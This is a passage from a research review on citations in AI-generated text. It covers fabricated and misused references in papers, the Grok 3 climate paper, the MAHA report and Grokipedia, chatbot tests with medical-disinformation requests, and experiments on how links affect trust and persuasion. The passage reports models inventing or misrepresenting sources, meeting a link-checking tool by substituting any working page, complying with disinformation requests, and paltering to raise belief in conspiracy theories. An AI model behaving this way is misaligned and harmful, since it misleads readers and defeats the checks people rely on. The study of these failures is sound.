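Problems like this date back to the first chatbots with web search. A 2023 study by Liu, Zhang and Liang, cited by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, found that early AI search engines often cited sources inaccurately.

### Fabricated references in published papers

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues published the largest count of fabricated references so far, based on 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and then searched Google Scholar for any titles they had not found. Some genuine references always fail such a check, for instance because the source is obscure, so they used the failure rate from before the spread of language models as a baseline and counted only the excess as fabricated.

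| Collection | Fabricated share of references, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| SSRN (social science preprints) | 1.91% |
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |

This gives an estimated 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. The estimate is probably too low, because a reference with a real title and invented authors passes the check. The total across all papers must be higher still, since the four collections cover only a fraction of the scientific literature. The method estimates an overall number and can't prove that a model invented any particular reference, but fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates.

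Most of the affected papers contained only a few fabricated references among many real ones. When preprints with untraceable references later appeared in journals, about 85% of those references remained in the published versions.

Bienz and colleagues found a similar change in a much smaller sample that they checked by hand. The 2021 proceedings of four computing conferences contained no references with untraceable or substantially reworded titles, while the 2025 proceedings contained 38, in 13 of 353 papers.

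### Has retrieval replaced fabricated citations with misused ones?

The most direct comparison comes from the 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 with and without web search. Their figures imply the following for every 100 links.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| The link doesn't work | 31 | 1 |
| The page exists but supports nothing in the answer | 30 | 4 |
| The page supports at least one statement | 39 | 95 |

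Web search greatly reduced both dead links and links to real pages that did not support the answer. Dead links almost disappeared, so the share of bad links that led to real pages rose from about half to more than four-fifths. The test is lenient, because a page passes if it supports any statement in the answer, even one it was not cited for.

The 2026 results of Onweller and colleagues show the same imbalance under a stricter test. GPT-5.4 failed on more than half of the claims checked, and all of its links worked, so every failure involved a real page. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 52 of every 100 claims, and dead links could explain at most 6 of those failures. The study did not test the same models without search, so it can't show whether retrieval caused the imbalance.

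Language models still invent some links even when they can search the web. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links from ten systems with some form of web search. Between 3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 13% (Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode) of each system's links were dead and had no copy in the Internet Archive. The researchers class these as invented, although a few may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

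Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool for checking whether links work. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. But the tool doesn't check whether a page supports the claim it is cited for, so a model can pass the test by replacing a dead link with any working page on the same topic. Tools like this could turn some fabricated citations into misused ones, and the researchers did not measure how often that happened.

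Fabricated references in published papers became more common while retrieval was spreading. Zhao and colleagues found that the rise was steepest from mid-2024 and suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed. Their count depends on how many authors use models and how carefully they check the output, so it can rise even if each new model fabricates fewer references.

No comparable count exists for misused citations. Zhao and colleagues describe them as more common than fabricated ones and harder to detect, but did not measure them. To find out whether they have increased, researchers would have to compare citing sentences with the cited papers in samples from before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Misused citations were already common before then. Baethge and Jergas estimated an 8% rate of major quotation errors in medical papers, about 30 times the rate of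 fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for biomedical papers in August 2025.

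## Is machine-written misinformation with scientific references already in circulation?

Yes, although it is often hard to prove that a model wrote it. In 2025, a paper with the language model Grok 3 as its lead author denied that humans are the main cause of climate change and reached a large audience. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok models, has cited sources for statements they don't support. In other cases, including a US government report, the evidence that a model was involved is circumstantial.

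### Will models write it on request?

Models often misuse sources by accident. *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone could also deliberately make them mislead people. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta to give false answers, in a scientific tone, to health questions such as whether 5G causes infertility. They also asked for invented references attributed to real, leading journals, according to Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025). The researchers concluded that the models were vulnerable to this misuse, as was the GPT Store, where OpenAI's customers share customised chatbots.

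These citations were fabricated, since they named real journals but papers that did not exist. The study did not test whether a model would find a real paper and misrepresent it on request. A model with retrieval probably could, since recent systems often do this without being asked.

*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* describes a similar test, in which researchers asked models for false medical text with supporting references. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 fulfilled nearly all the requests. The most resistant model, a version of GPT-4o in Microsoft's Copilot, refused 15 of 50. These figures count refusals and don't measure whether the references were real.

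A later test found much larger differences between systems. In November 2025, Modi, Alex and colleagues sent 90 requests to each of six public chatbots (*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, 2026). The requests covered six false claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. Thirty asked for disinformation directly, and 60 disguised their purpose. The table shows how many requests produced a false claim presented as fact.

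| Chatbot | Direct requests (of 30) | Disguised requests (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 46 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 35 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 52 |

ChatGPT and Claude refused or corrected every request, so strong safeguards are feasible. Gemini's results show that testing only direct requests can be misleading. Safeguards can also get worse. Copilot refused every direct request in a 2023 version of the test but complied with almost half in 2025.

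The researchers counted false claims whether or not they had references, so these figures are not rates of false citation. Tests like this also can't show how often people make such requests, which is why the public cases matter.

### The climate paper with Grok 3 as lead author

In March 2025 the online journal *Science of Climate Change* published *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Cohler, Legates and colleagues, 2025), which argues that natural causes, not human emissions, dominate changes in the climate. The paper lists "Grok 3 beta" as first author, followed by four people.

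According to the paper's statement on contributions, Grok 3 wrote the entire manuscript. But its human co-authors, who include Willie Soon, pointed out that it had omitted recent papers by researchers such as Soon and Hermann Harde, and the model changed its assessment after they presented the evidence. The statement still describes the final version as Grok 3's "true belief". If a model changes its conclusion after its users show it papers they chose, including their own, the new conclusion is poor evidence of independent judgement.

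The co-authors also had to correct "numerous inaccuracies" in the model's references, and some remain. The conclusion cites reference 18 for a 2022 study by Harde, but reference 18 is a paper on Antarctic ice. The paper also appears to misuse at least one citation. It states that climate models, including one called CESM2, share about half their code, and cites a 2005 correction to an article on soot and global warming. CESM2 came out more than a decade after that correction.

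Cohler and colleagues do, though, cite papers that argue for many of their main claims. Their selection of papers is the bigger problem. Five of the 47 references are to *Science of Climate Change* itself, and another is to a YouTube lecture. Web pages about masks similarly cited papers that suited their position.

People who promoted the paper treated its machine authorship as an advantage. The Substack newsletter post *AI-Led Study Says Natural Drivers Dominate Climate Variability* announced, "The lead author is an AI program!" A blog post by Robert Malone, known for spreading vaccine misinformation, received more than a million views, according to Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?*. The website Slay News said the paper "has confirmed" that climate change is a hoax. In an AFP report carried by Tuoi Tre News (2025), computing and ethics researchers warned against treating papers with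 AI authors as neutral.

The paper's byline listed Grok 3, so fact-checkers did not have to uncover the model's involvement and instead examined the claim that the paper was peer-reviewed. The journal accepted it 12 days after submission. Science Feedback could not find the journal in several databases of scientific literature, and notes that its publisher, the Norwegian Climate Realists, opposes mainstream climate science. Camp Constitution's *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate* reports that the paper's authors, again including Grok 3, demanded that AFP retract its article, which they called a "baseless, politically motivated attack".

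### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a US government commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published a report on chronic disease in children, known as the MAHA report. It had 522 footnotes. Reporters from the news site NOTUS spent five days checking them, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* lists seven sources that did not appear to exist, dozens of broken links, and bibliographic errors.

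Some of the fabricated references closely resembled real research. The report cited a non-existent paper under the name of the lung specialist Harold Farber for the claim that 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases are overprescribed. Farber had studied prescriptions for children in a single Medicaid programme in Texas, but he told NOTUS that this research would not justify such a general conclusion.

The reporters also found real studies that did not match what the report said about them.

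| What the report said | What the study covered |
|---|---|
| Therapy alone works as well as psychiatric medication, or better | Antidepressants compared with each other and with a placebo, but not with therapy |
| Screen time affects children's sleep | College students |
| Antipsychotic prescriptions for children rose by 800% between 1993 and 2009 | An eightfold increase between 1995 and 2005 |

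The first is clearly a misused citation, because the study could not have supported the claim. The third is a milder error, because the study did find a large increase.

Someone probably used a language model in preparing the MAHA report, but this is unproven. The Washington Post found that some links contained a text marker that ChatGPT users have also reported in its output, according to PolitiFact. This suggests that someone copied links from ChatGPT, but they may have used it only to find sources for text that people wrote. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, said that the report resembled earlier cases involving AI but that nobody could know for certain, according to Law360's *MAHA Report's Fake Citations A Red Flag For Experts*. A government spokesperson did not answer questions about AI.

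Experts quoted in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) consider both citations of non-existent papers and misdescriptions of real ones to be hallmarks of AI. Misdescriptions are much weaker evidence of AI use, because people were misdescribing papers long before chatbots existed.

Officials dismissed the problems as minor citation and formatting errors. They reworded some passages and replaced the fabricated references with sources that, according to PolitiFact, backed the findings.

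### Machine-written papers on Google Scholar

A false claim can also cite a real paper that a machine wrote. In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider and colleagues (2024) searched for two stock phrases that chatbots use to describe the limits of their knowledge. They found 227 papers and judged that 139 of them probably involved deceptive or undisclosed use of a model.

Of these, 89 were in journals outside the main scholarly indexes, 19 were in indexed journals, and the others were student or working papers. Forty-seven concerned health or the environment, and the researchers found copies of those at 102 web addresses. Because of these copies, a journal can't easily remove such a paper from circulation by retracting it.

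The leftover phrases are strong evidence that a model wrote part of each paper, but not that a paper's conclusions are false or its citations misused. Haider and colleagues warn of "evidence hacking", the coordinated manipulation of the evidence that society relies on, but only as a risk. Many authors may simply have wanted another publication.

If someone cites one of these papers for a false claim, a reader who checks will find that the paper exists, and it may even support the claim.

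### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. It had about 885,000 articles at launch and more than six million by mid-January 2026, according to Dezső in *Elon Musk's latest move*. Grok models write the articles, or adapt them from Wikipedia, and choose the references. Some entries support conspiracy theories, including one that sets out an "empirical basis" for the claim that migration is part of a plan to eliminate white people.

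Both misused and fabricated citations occur. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, checked the entry on the Canadian singer Feist. The entry said that her father had died in May 2021 and cited a 2017 ranking of indie rock songs, which could not have mentioned his death. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, the journalist Charlie Savage (2026) found that Grokipedia's entry on him described articles that did not exist.

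These are individual examples, and the large audits don't show how common such cases are, because they measured what kinds of sources Grokipedia cites, not whether those sources support its claims. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all the Grokipedia articles available at launch. Sources that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable" made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times.

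The audits seem to disagree about academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among the 100 websites that Grokipedia cited most, compared with two for Wikipedia. But *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025; updated October 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of articles on heavily edited topics and found that academic works made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations but only about 10% of Grokipedia's.

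The results differ partly because the second study classified the cited work rather than the website. About 10% of the Wikipedia citations linked to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and most of these counted as academic. The top 100 websites also accounted for only about a quarter of Grokipedia's citations. The newer figures therefore better indicate how much Grokipedia relies on research, at least for prominent topics. On those topics, Grokipedia relies less on scientific sources for credibility than Wikipedia does.

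Grokipedia also cites its own family of models. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to users' shared conversations with the Grok chatbot. In one, a user asked for "dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and Grok's answer included a note that it was partly speculative. Verhofstadt's entry repeated a claim from that answer near the start and cited the conversation as its source. The conversation supports the claim, but it isn't independent evidence.

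Corrections to Grokipedia have been unreliable. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that by February 2026 Grok was both suggesting and approving most edits. In August, DiResta and Robertson reported that the editing process had halted (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, 2026). According to ThePrint, no entry had changed for more than three months, as far as the two could tell.

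### Do conspiracy channels use chatbots as an authority?

Most of the Telegram collections described earlier end before ChatGPT's release or within months of it, so they are too old to use for this question. The more recent Brazilian anti-vaccine collection would be a better place to look, but unlabelled machine text would be hard to identify even there, because a short post rarely contains a phrase that reveals a model wrote it.

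Evidence that people treat a model's output as an authority is clearer outside Telegram. The promotion of the Grok 3 paper relied on that authority, and Grokipedia links to shared chatbot conversations as sources, just as it does to published work. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes how Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, has added a chatbot that users can consult while arguing with each other. The chatbot's availability doesn't show how often people cite it or whether its answers support conspiracy theories, and it may well contradict the person who asked.

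### How channels and models differ as producers

The clearest difference is volume. The heaviest posters in Choi's German collection averaged 666 posts a day. Between its launch and mid-January, Grokipedia added an average of more than 60,000 articles a day, although it adapted many of the early ones from Wikipedia. A model can also write a long list of references in seconds, while a person who wants to misuse a paper must first find a suitable one.

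Making the references convincing can still take a lot of work. The Grok 3 paper needed extensive corrections by its human authors. Someone who skips that work can publish far more, but will leave errors that are easy to find. Either way, checking is slow. At the pace of the NOTUS reporters, a team would need about ten days per thousand citations.

Intent is harder to compare. A channel owner may twist a paper deliberately or misunderstand it, and readers often can't tell which from the post alone. Modi and colleagues point out that when a model is misused to deceive, the intent lies with the person misusing it. Many of a model's false citations involve no such intent, because the user wanted a correct answer. The Grok 3 paper falls between these cases, because its human authors openly steered the model towards a conclusion but may well have believed it.

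The tone differs too. Telegram posters often link to a source to attack it or to call people to a protest. Models usually write in an even, formal style, and may use the same style for a conspiracy theory as for an article on indie music. This difference is probably smaller for scientific-looking posts, which tended to be more neutral than other posts in Choi's collection.

A channel that keeps returning to the same theory can build a continuing story and choose papers that fit it. What a chatbot says depends more on the user, because models tend to follow the slant of a question. A company that controls a model could still use it to give millions of pages a consistent slant. Triedman and Mantzarlis saw signs of this in a few Grokipedia entries on controversial subjects, but considered the sample too small to establish a pattern.

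### Which cases come to light

In all of these cases, someone either disclosed the model's role or was careless. The Grok 3 paper and Grokipedia carry the model's name. Haider and colleagues could find only papers whose authors had left a chatbot's stock phrases in the text. The MAHA report attracted attention because some of its sources did not exist. A text that cited real papers, contained no stock phrases and did not disclose the model's role would probably escape detection by all of these methods.

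Fabricated citations are also overrepresented among the errors people find. The NOTUS reporters could check whether a paper existed by searching for its title or reading a journal's table of contents. To confirm that a real study did not support a claim, they had to compare the study with the claim or ask the researchers. They could therefore count seven apparently non-existent sources but give only examples of misused ones.

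A hypothetical example shows how large this distortion could be. Suppose a set of machine-written reports contains 20 fabricated citations and 200 misused ones. If checkers catch 90% of the fabricated citations and 5% of the misused ones, they will report 18 fabricated citations and 10 misused ones. Fabrication would then look almost twice as common as misuse, even though there were ten times as many misused citations. To avoid this, researchers would have to draw a random sample of citations and read every source in it, including those that look respectable.

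## Do citations raise trust in text that a machine wrote?

People trust a machine-written answer slightly more when it includes links. In the two experiments that measured this most directly, the increase was about 0.17 and 0.07 standard deviations. The quality of the links made little difference, partly because readers could rarely judge it. Chatbots can also change what people believe, sometimes by a lot, but the experiments that show this did not vary citations. No published experiment seems to have compared the citation effect in human and machine text, so nobody knows whether it transfers from one to the other.

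### Links on answers to people's own questions

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. GPT-4 wrote the answers in March 2024, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Participants saw no links, one link or five links with every answer, depending on their group, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

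GPT-4 wrote each answer before any links were chosen. The researchers' website then sent the answer to Google and attached the top result or the top five. These "valid" links were only pages that Google ranked as relevant, and the paper does not report whether they supported the answers. About 44% of the participants who saw links got random ones instead, taken from the search results for earlier participants' questions.

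| Links per answer | Average trust | Answers rated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

Answers with one link and answers with five both earned significantly more trust than answers with none. Five links did no better than one.

The evidence that random links raise trust is thin, although Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that they do. In the main regression, valid links raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no links, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random links than with valid ones. Trust was therefore about 0.13 points higher with random links than with no links, but the researchers did not test whether this gap differed from zero. The gap may well be larger, because in the raw averages trust was 0.41 points higher with links (valid and random combined) than without, while the regression figures imply a difference of only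 about 0.28.

The only direct comparison is between answers with random links that participants had checked and answers without links. The answers with links averaged 7.55 and those without averaged 7.73, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.38). Random links probably raise trust when readers don't check them, but there is no sign that they do so after a check.

Each link appeared as a number in brackets, and participants had to move the mouse over the number to see the web address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with links (9.77%), so in the other 90% a random link looked the same as a valid one.

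This makes the 0.27-point penalty for random links hard to explain. If participants saw the address in only about one answer in ten, trust in those answers would have to drop by about 2.7 points to lower the overall average by 0.27. But trust in the checked answers with random links averaged only about 0.6 points lower than trust in all answers with links. Seeing a bad link could also have lowered trust in later answers, but the researchers looked for such a decline and found none. Much of the penalty may be due to chance.

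The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. If each person's ratings correlated with one another at 0.3, the margins of error would be nearly twice as wide as reported. The overall effect of links would still be statistically significant, but the penalty for random links would not.

Of the 197 participants who saw links, 83 (42%) checked at least one. The figure was 58% for people who saw five links and 25% for those who saw one. Men, liberals and people in cities checked more often.

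Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose links they checked. They checked a link by moving the mouse over it, which showed only its address and not the source itself. Ding and colleagues had predicted the lower ratings from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so people check when they already have doubts. But seeing the address might also have created doubts. Because participants chose what to check, the data can't separate the two explanations.

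### Broken and irrelevant links in AI search

Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger, preregistered experiment for *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed each of 4,927 US adults the summaries that Google's AI wrote for nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines for adults. The sample matched the population on gender and ethnicity and roughly on age, although it had too few people over 65.

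The researchers showed one group the AI answers without links and another group the same answers with clickable links. They showed a third group the same text without links, laid out like an ordinary Google result, and told them that AI had not created it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and biased. The trust score is the average of the five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. The ratings for accuracy and believability come close to measuring whether people believe the answer.

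| Compared with AI answers without links | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers with links | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| Ordinary search result without links | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| AI answers with uncertain passages highlighted | −0.157 | −0.179 |

The increase from links is small, and highlighting uncertain passages lowered trust by more than links raised it.

As in the first experiment, the main analysis treats several ratings by one person as independent. Li and Aral also ran a test that avoids this problem, reshuffling participants between groups 500 times and counting how often the reshuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. The effect of links on trust remained statistically significant (p = 0.030). The difference in trust between AI and ordinary search did not (p = 0.272), although the difference in willingness to share did (p = 0.024). The evidence for the paper's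 headline claim, that people trust AI search less than traditional search, is therefore weak.

To test whether link quality mattered, Li and Aral replaced one link in some of the answers. They used a broken link for five questions and a working link to an irrelevant page for two. Trust fell by 0.021 points, which was not significant. They conclude that links build trust even when they are invented or broken.

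That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment tested only a mild case. The researchers changed a single link and left the text alone, so an answer with a bad link was still as accurate as before. The result for irrelevant pages is also very imprecise. The estimated change was −0.009 points, with a margin of error of about 0.13. That margin is larger than the 0.091-point benefit of having links, so an irrelevant link could have eliminated the benefit without the experiment detecting it.

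Participants who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each question. Even so, those whose first answer contained a bad link did not trust that answer or later ones significantly less.

### A real answer with a misused source

The researchers left two of the nine answers out of the test of bad links because Google's AI had already made mistakes in them. One answer, about government policy to fight inflation, listed higher public spending and tax cuts, which are ways to fight deflation. Its sources included an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The other answer gave a tetanus booster every ten years as "recommended for age 19-26", but the article it cited had a much wider recommended age range.

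Both are misused citations that a commercial system produced without anyone asking for them. Because Li and Aral randomly assigned people to see links or not, their experiment is also a small, accidental test of how such citations affect trust. Links significantly raised trust in the inflation answer but had no significant effect on trust in the vaccine answer.

In one case, readers trusted a wrong answer more when it came with links, including one to a source about the opposite problem. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to citation laundering by a machine, but it is only one answer. With nine questions tested separately, an occasional significant result could be due to chance, and readers may have responded to the answer's other links. Links also raised trust significantly for the questions on jobs that AI might replace and on civilian oversight of the police, but not for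 those on gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare or climate change.

Links had a larger effect on people without a college degree and people who worked outside technology. They also influenced Democrats more than Republicans.

### Source icons beside right and wrong answers

Unlike the researchers in the first two experiments, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) set out to vary whether the answers were true. In *When Should I Trust This?*, 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

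Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw source icons below it, or a label or percentage showing how confident the chatbot was. One group saw source icons together with wording that made the answer sound more or less certain.

These additions had very small effects. People trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with a confidence percentage (a difference of 0.16 standard deviations), but not significantly more than the answer alone. This doesn't contradict the two earlier experiments. The paper's statistics imply that only about 520 people saw the answer with just source icons added and about 520 saw the answer alone. That gives a margin of error of roughly 0.12 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.07. Icons in a screenshot are also a weak kind of citation, because nobody can open them.

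Participants were poor at spotting errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of wrong answers at 3.63 on average and right answers at 3.78. Most readers apparently couldn't judge the content themselves, which is when one might expect a citation to matter most.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct. After that, participants trusted right answers 1.9 standard deviations more than wrong ones, and the icons and confidence labels no longer made a significant difference. Knowing whether an answer is right seems to affect trust far more than signs of reliability do. In everyday use, though, people rarely find out straight after reading an answer, so the small initial effect of those signs may last.

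Participants trusted the medical answers least, whichever icons or labels they saw. This could be because people are more careful about health. But there was only one medical question, and both answers to it ended by telling the user to consult a healthcare professional, which may have made readers cautious.

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people who used chatbots. One said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". If many people think this way, a link may work differently in a machine's answer than in a person's post, because readers may take it as a sign that the machine looked something up instead of making it up. They would be wrong in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, because the website added the links after GPT-4 had written the answer.

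### Answers that challenge political beliefs

Citations might raise trust less when readers already hold strong opinions. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) tested this with 66 Americans who described themselves as liberal or conservative. Participants saw screenshots of six answers on divisive subjects such as abortion, gun laws and immigration. The researchers had told GPT-4o to answer as a Democrat, an independent or a Republican would, with either three citations or none.

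Citations had no significant effect on participants' trust in the chatbot's performance or morality, whether its answers confirmed or challenged their beliefs. Answers that confirmed their beliefs scored 0.55 points higher than challenging answers on a seven-point scale for trust in the chatbot's performance, and 0.97 points higher for trust in its morality.

The sample is too small to show that citations have no effect. Each person rated three answers with citations and three without. If ratings typically varied by 1 point around a person's own average, the margin of error on the effect of citations would be about 0.2 points, twice the size of the effect in the large search experiment. GPT-4o wrote the cited and uncited answers separately, so they also differed in wording.

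Still, a citation would plausibly do little to raise trust in an answer about abortion, where people disagree about values as well as facts. Participants who asked Ding and colleagues' chatbot their own questions could choose ones with clear factual answers. That may be one reason links had a larger effect there than in the search experiment, where five of the nine questions came from policy debates.

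### Do people trust text less when they know a machine wrote it?

Labels that reveal AI authorship often lower ratings a little, but not always. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes several experiments with mixed results. In an experiment by Böhm and colleagues, people who learned that AI had written some advice considered the author less competent, but their opinion of the advice and their intention to use or share it did not change. In another experiment, people found arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label, especially if the label described the human as an expert.

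That second result matters for scientific claims because a post that misuses a paper often relies on an expert's authority too, while a chatbot that cites the same paper has the paper's authority but not a professor's. None of the labelling experiments described in the survey appears to have compared texts about scientific findings with and without references, so it is unclear whether a reference would make up for the AI label.

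A smaller experiment did use pseudoscience. For *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), researchers had AI generate dialogues about health, some accurate and some moderately or strongly pseudoscientific. They then asked readers to say who had produced them. About 62% recognised that AI was involved, while 28% thought that two people were talking. The two groups gave the dialogues practically the same average credibility rating, 4.11 and 4.18 respectively.

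People who recognised the AI text therefore did not become more sceptical. But the researchers did not randomly assign beliefs about who wrote the text. People who recognise AI text may also use AI a lot and like it, which could hide a negative effect of knowing that AI wrote it. Judging by the percentages, the sample was also probably only about 100 people.

When text isn't labeled as human or machine-written, the quality of the prose may matter more to readers than its origin. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) compared texts by people and by ChatGPT in three layouts, one resembling Wikipedia. More than 600 participants rated both as equally competent and trustworthy, but found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more captivating. Models have improved a great deal since then, so their prose now seems unlikely to reveal that a claim is false. The experiment did not vary whether the texts cited anything.

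### From trust to belief

*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) is a rare experiment that varied citations in machine-written answers and measured how much participants agreed with claims. Participants used a chatbot to look for information and saw its sources in one of four designs or not at all. The designs had limited effects on credibility ratings. But participants who saw the sources in a sidebar, next to the text they belonged to, came to agree more with the claims about their topic.

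For human authors, naming a source seemed to affect credibility more than persuasion, so the opposite pattern here is surprising. It could be a real effect of keeping sources constantly in view. But only one of the four designs increased agreement, and one positive result among several designs and outcomes is not strong evidence. The experiment also was not designed to compare true claims with false ones.

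Larger experiments show how arguing with a model can change people's beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate its truth from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. A second model checked the theories against the web and classified about 91% of them as false.

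The table shows the results when the researchers asked the model to argue for the theory. The checking model scored the accuracy of each checkable claim that supported the model's side, and the last column gives the share that scored below 40 out of 100.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
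| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell. All the other models raised belief. The first version of GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against a theory and raised it by about as much when it argued for one.

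Models that made more false claims were not necessarily more persuasive. Gemini's claims were false about twice as often as Claude's, but Gemini raised belief less. Belief still rose by 10.7 points in the conversations where GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, was most accurate. Costello and colleagues describe how a model can mislead with true statements by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which they call "paltering". Anti-mask websites misled readers in the same way.

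The version of GPT-4o that could use only accurate arguments gives the best estimate of how well paltering works. In about 15% of its conversations, it did not argue for the theory, and many of these became arguments against it. In the rest, it kept 64% of standard GPT-4o's effect, or roughly 7.6 points, so mostly true statements had a substantial effect. But about 6% of the claims were still false, and the checker was a language model, which can make mistakes.

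These results show that a model doesn't need to invent evidence to spread a false belief. The table does not estimate how much citations contribute, because the researchers did not add or remove sources. Each conversation also contained about 35 specific, factual-sounding claims, and people could question the model and get a personal reply. That is a much stronger form of persuasion than a single link under a short answer.

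When a second conversation corrected the false claims from the first, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, as in the experiment with source icons, and people outside a laboratory may never receive one.

After Claude had argued for a theory, people's average belief in it rose by 23 points, but the share willing to publish a post supporting it rose by 8.8 percentage points, which was not quite significant (p = 0.057). A machine-written falsehood could therefore convince many readers without noticeably raising the number of posts or forwards.

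### Would more trust lead to more belief?

Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more before the conversation changed their minds more, whichever side the model took. Links make people trust an answer a little more, so citations might also make them easier to persuade. But trusting AI in general is different from trusting one answer, and people who trust AI may differ from others in many ways. Frequent users of AI, for instance, were harder to persuade.

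*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) gives better evidence, from an experiment that lowered trust. Researchers warned some of the 2,144 participants that a model was politically biased before it tried to correct their misconceptions. The strongest warning reduced the model's effect on belief by 28%, lowered general trust in chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations, and made people rate the model as less persuasive.

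Trust in the source therefore affects belief, but even an explicit warning about bias removed only about a quarter of the model's effect. This suggests that a small rise in trust from a few links probably adds little. The comparison is rough, because a warning about bias does more than change trust, and a cited paper may give readers a reason to believe the claim as well as to trust its author.

Models can also influence people without showing evidence for a particular claim. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), chatbots judged whether news headlines were true, and their verdicts significantly changed people's trust in the headlines even when the verdicts were wrong. Readers this willing to accept a chatbot's verdict may believe it without a citation.

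### The missing fourth group

Li and Aral had three of the four groups needed to test transfer, if ordinary search results can substitute for human text. The table shows trust relative to the AI answers without links.

| What participants were told | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| AI did not create the text | +0.043 | No such group |
| AI created the text | 0 | +0.091 |

If people in the missing group had scored 0.134 points, links would have added 0.091 points under both labels, and transfer would be complete. If they had scored 0.3, links would have added nearly three times as many points for text that people thought was not by AI as for text they thought was. The researchers' measurements are compatible with both outcomes.

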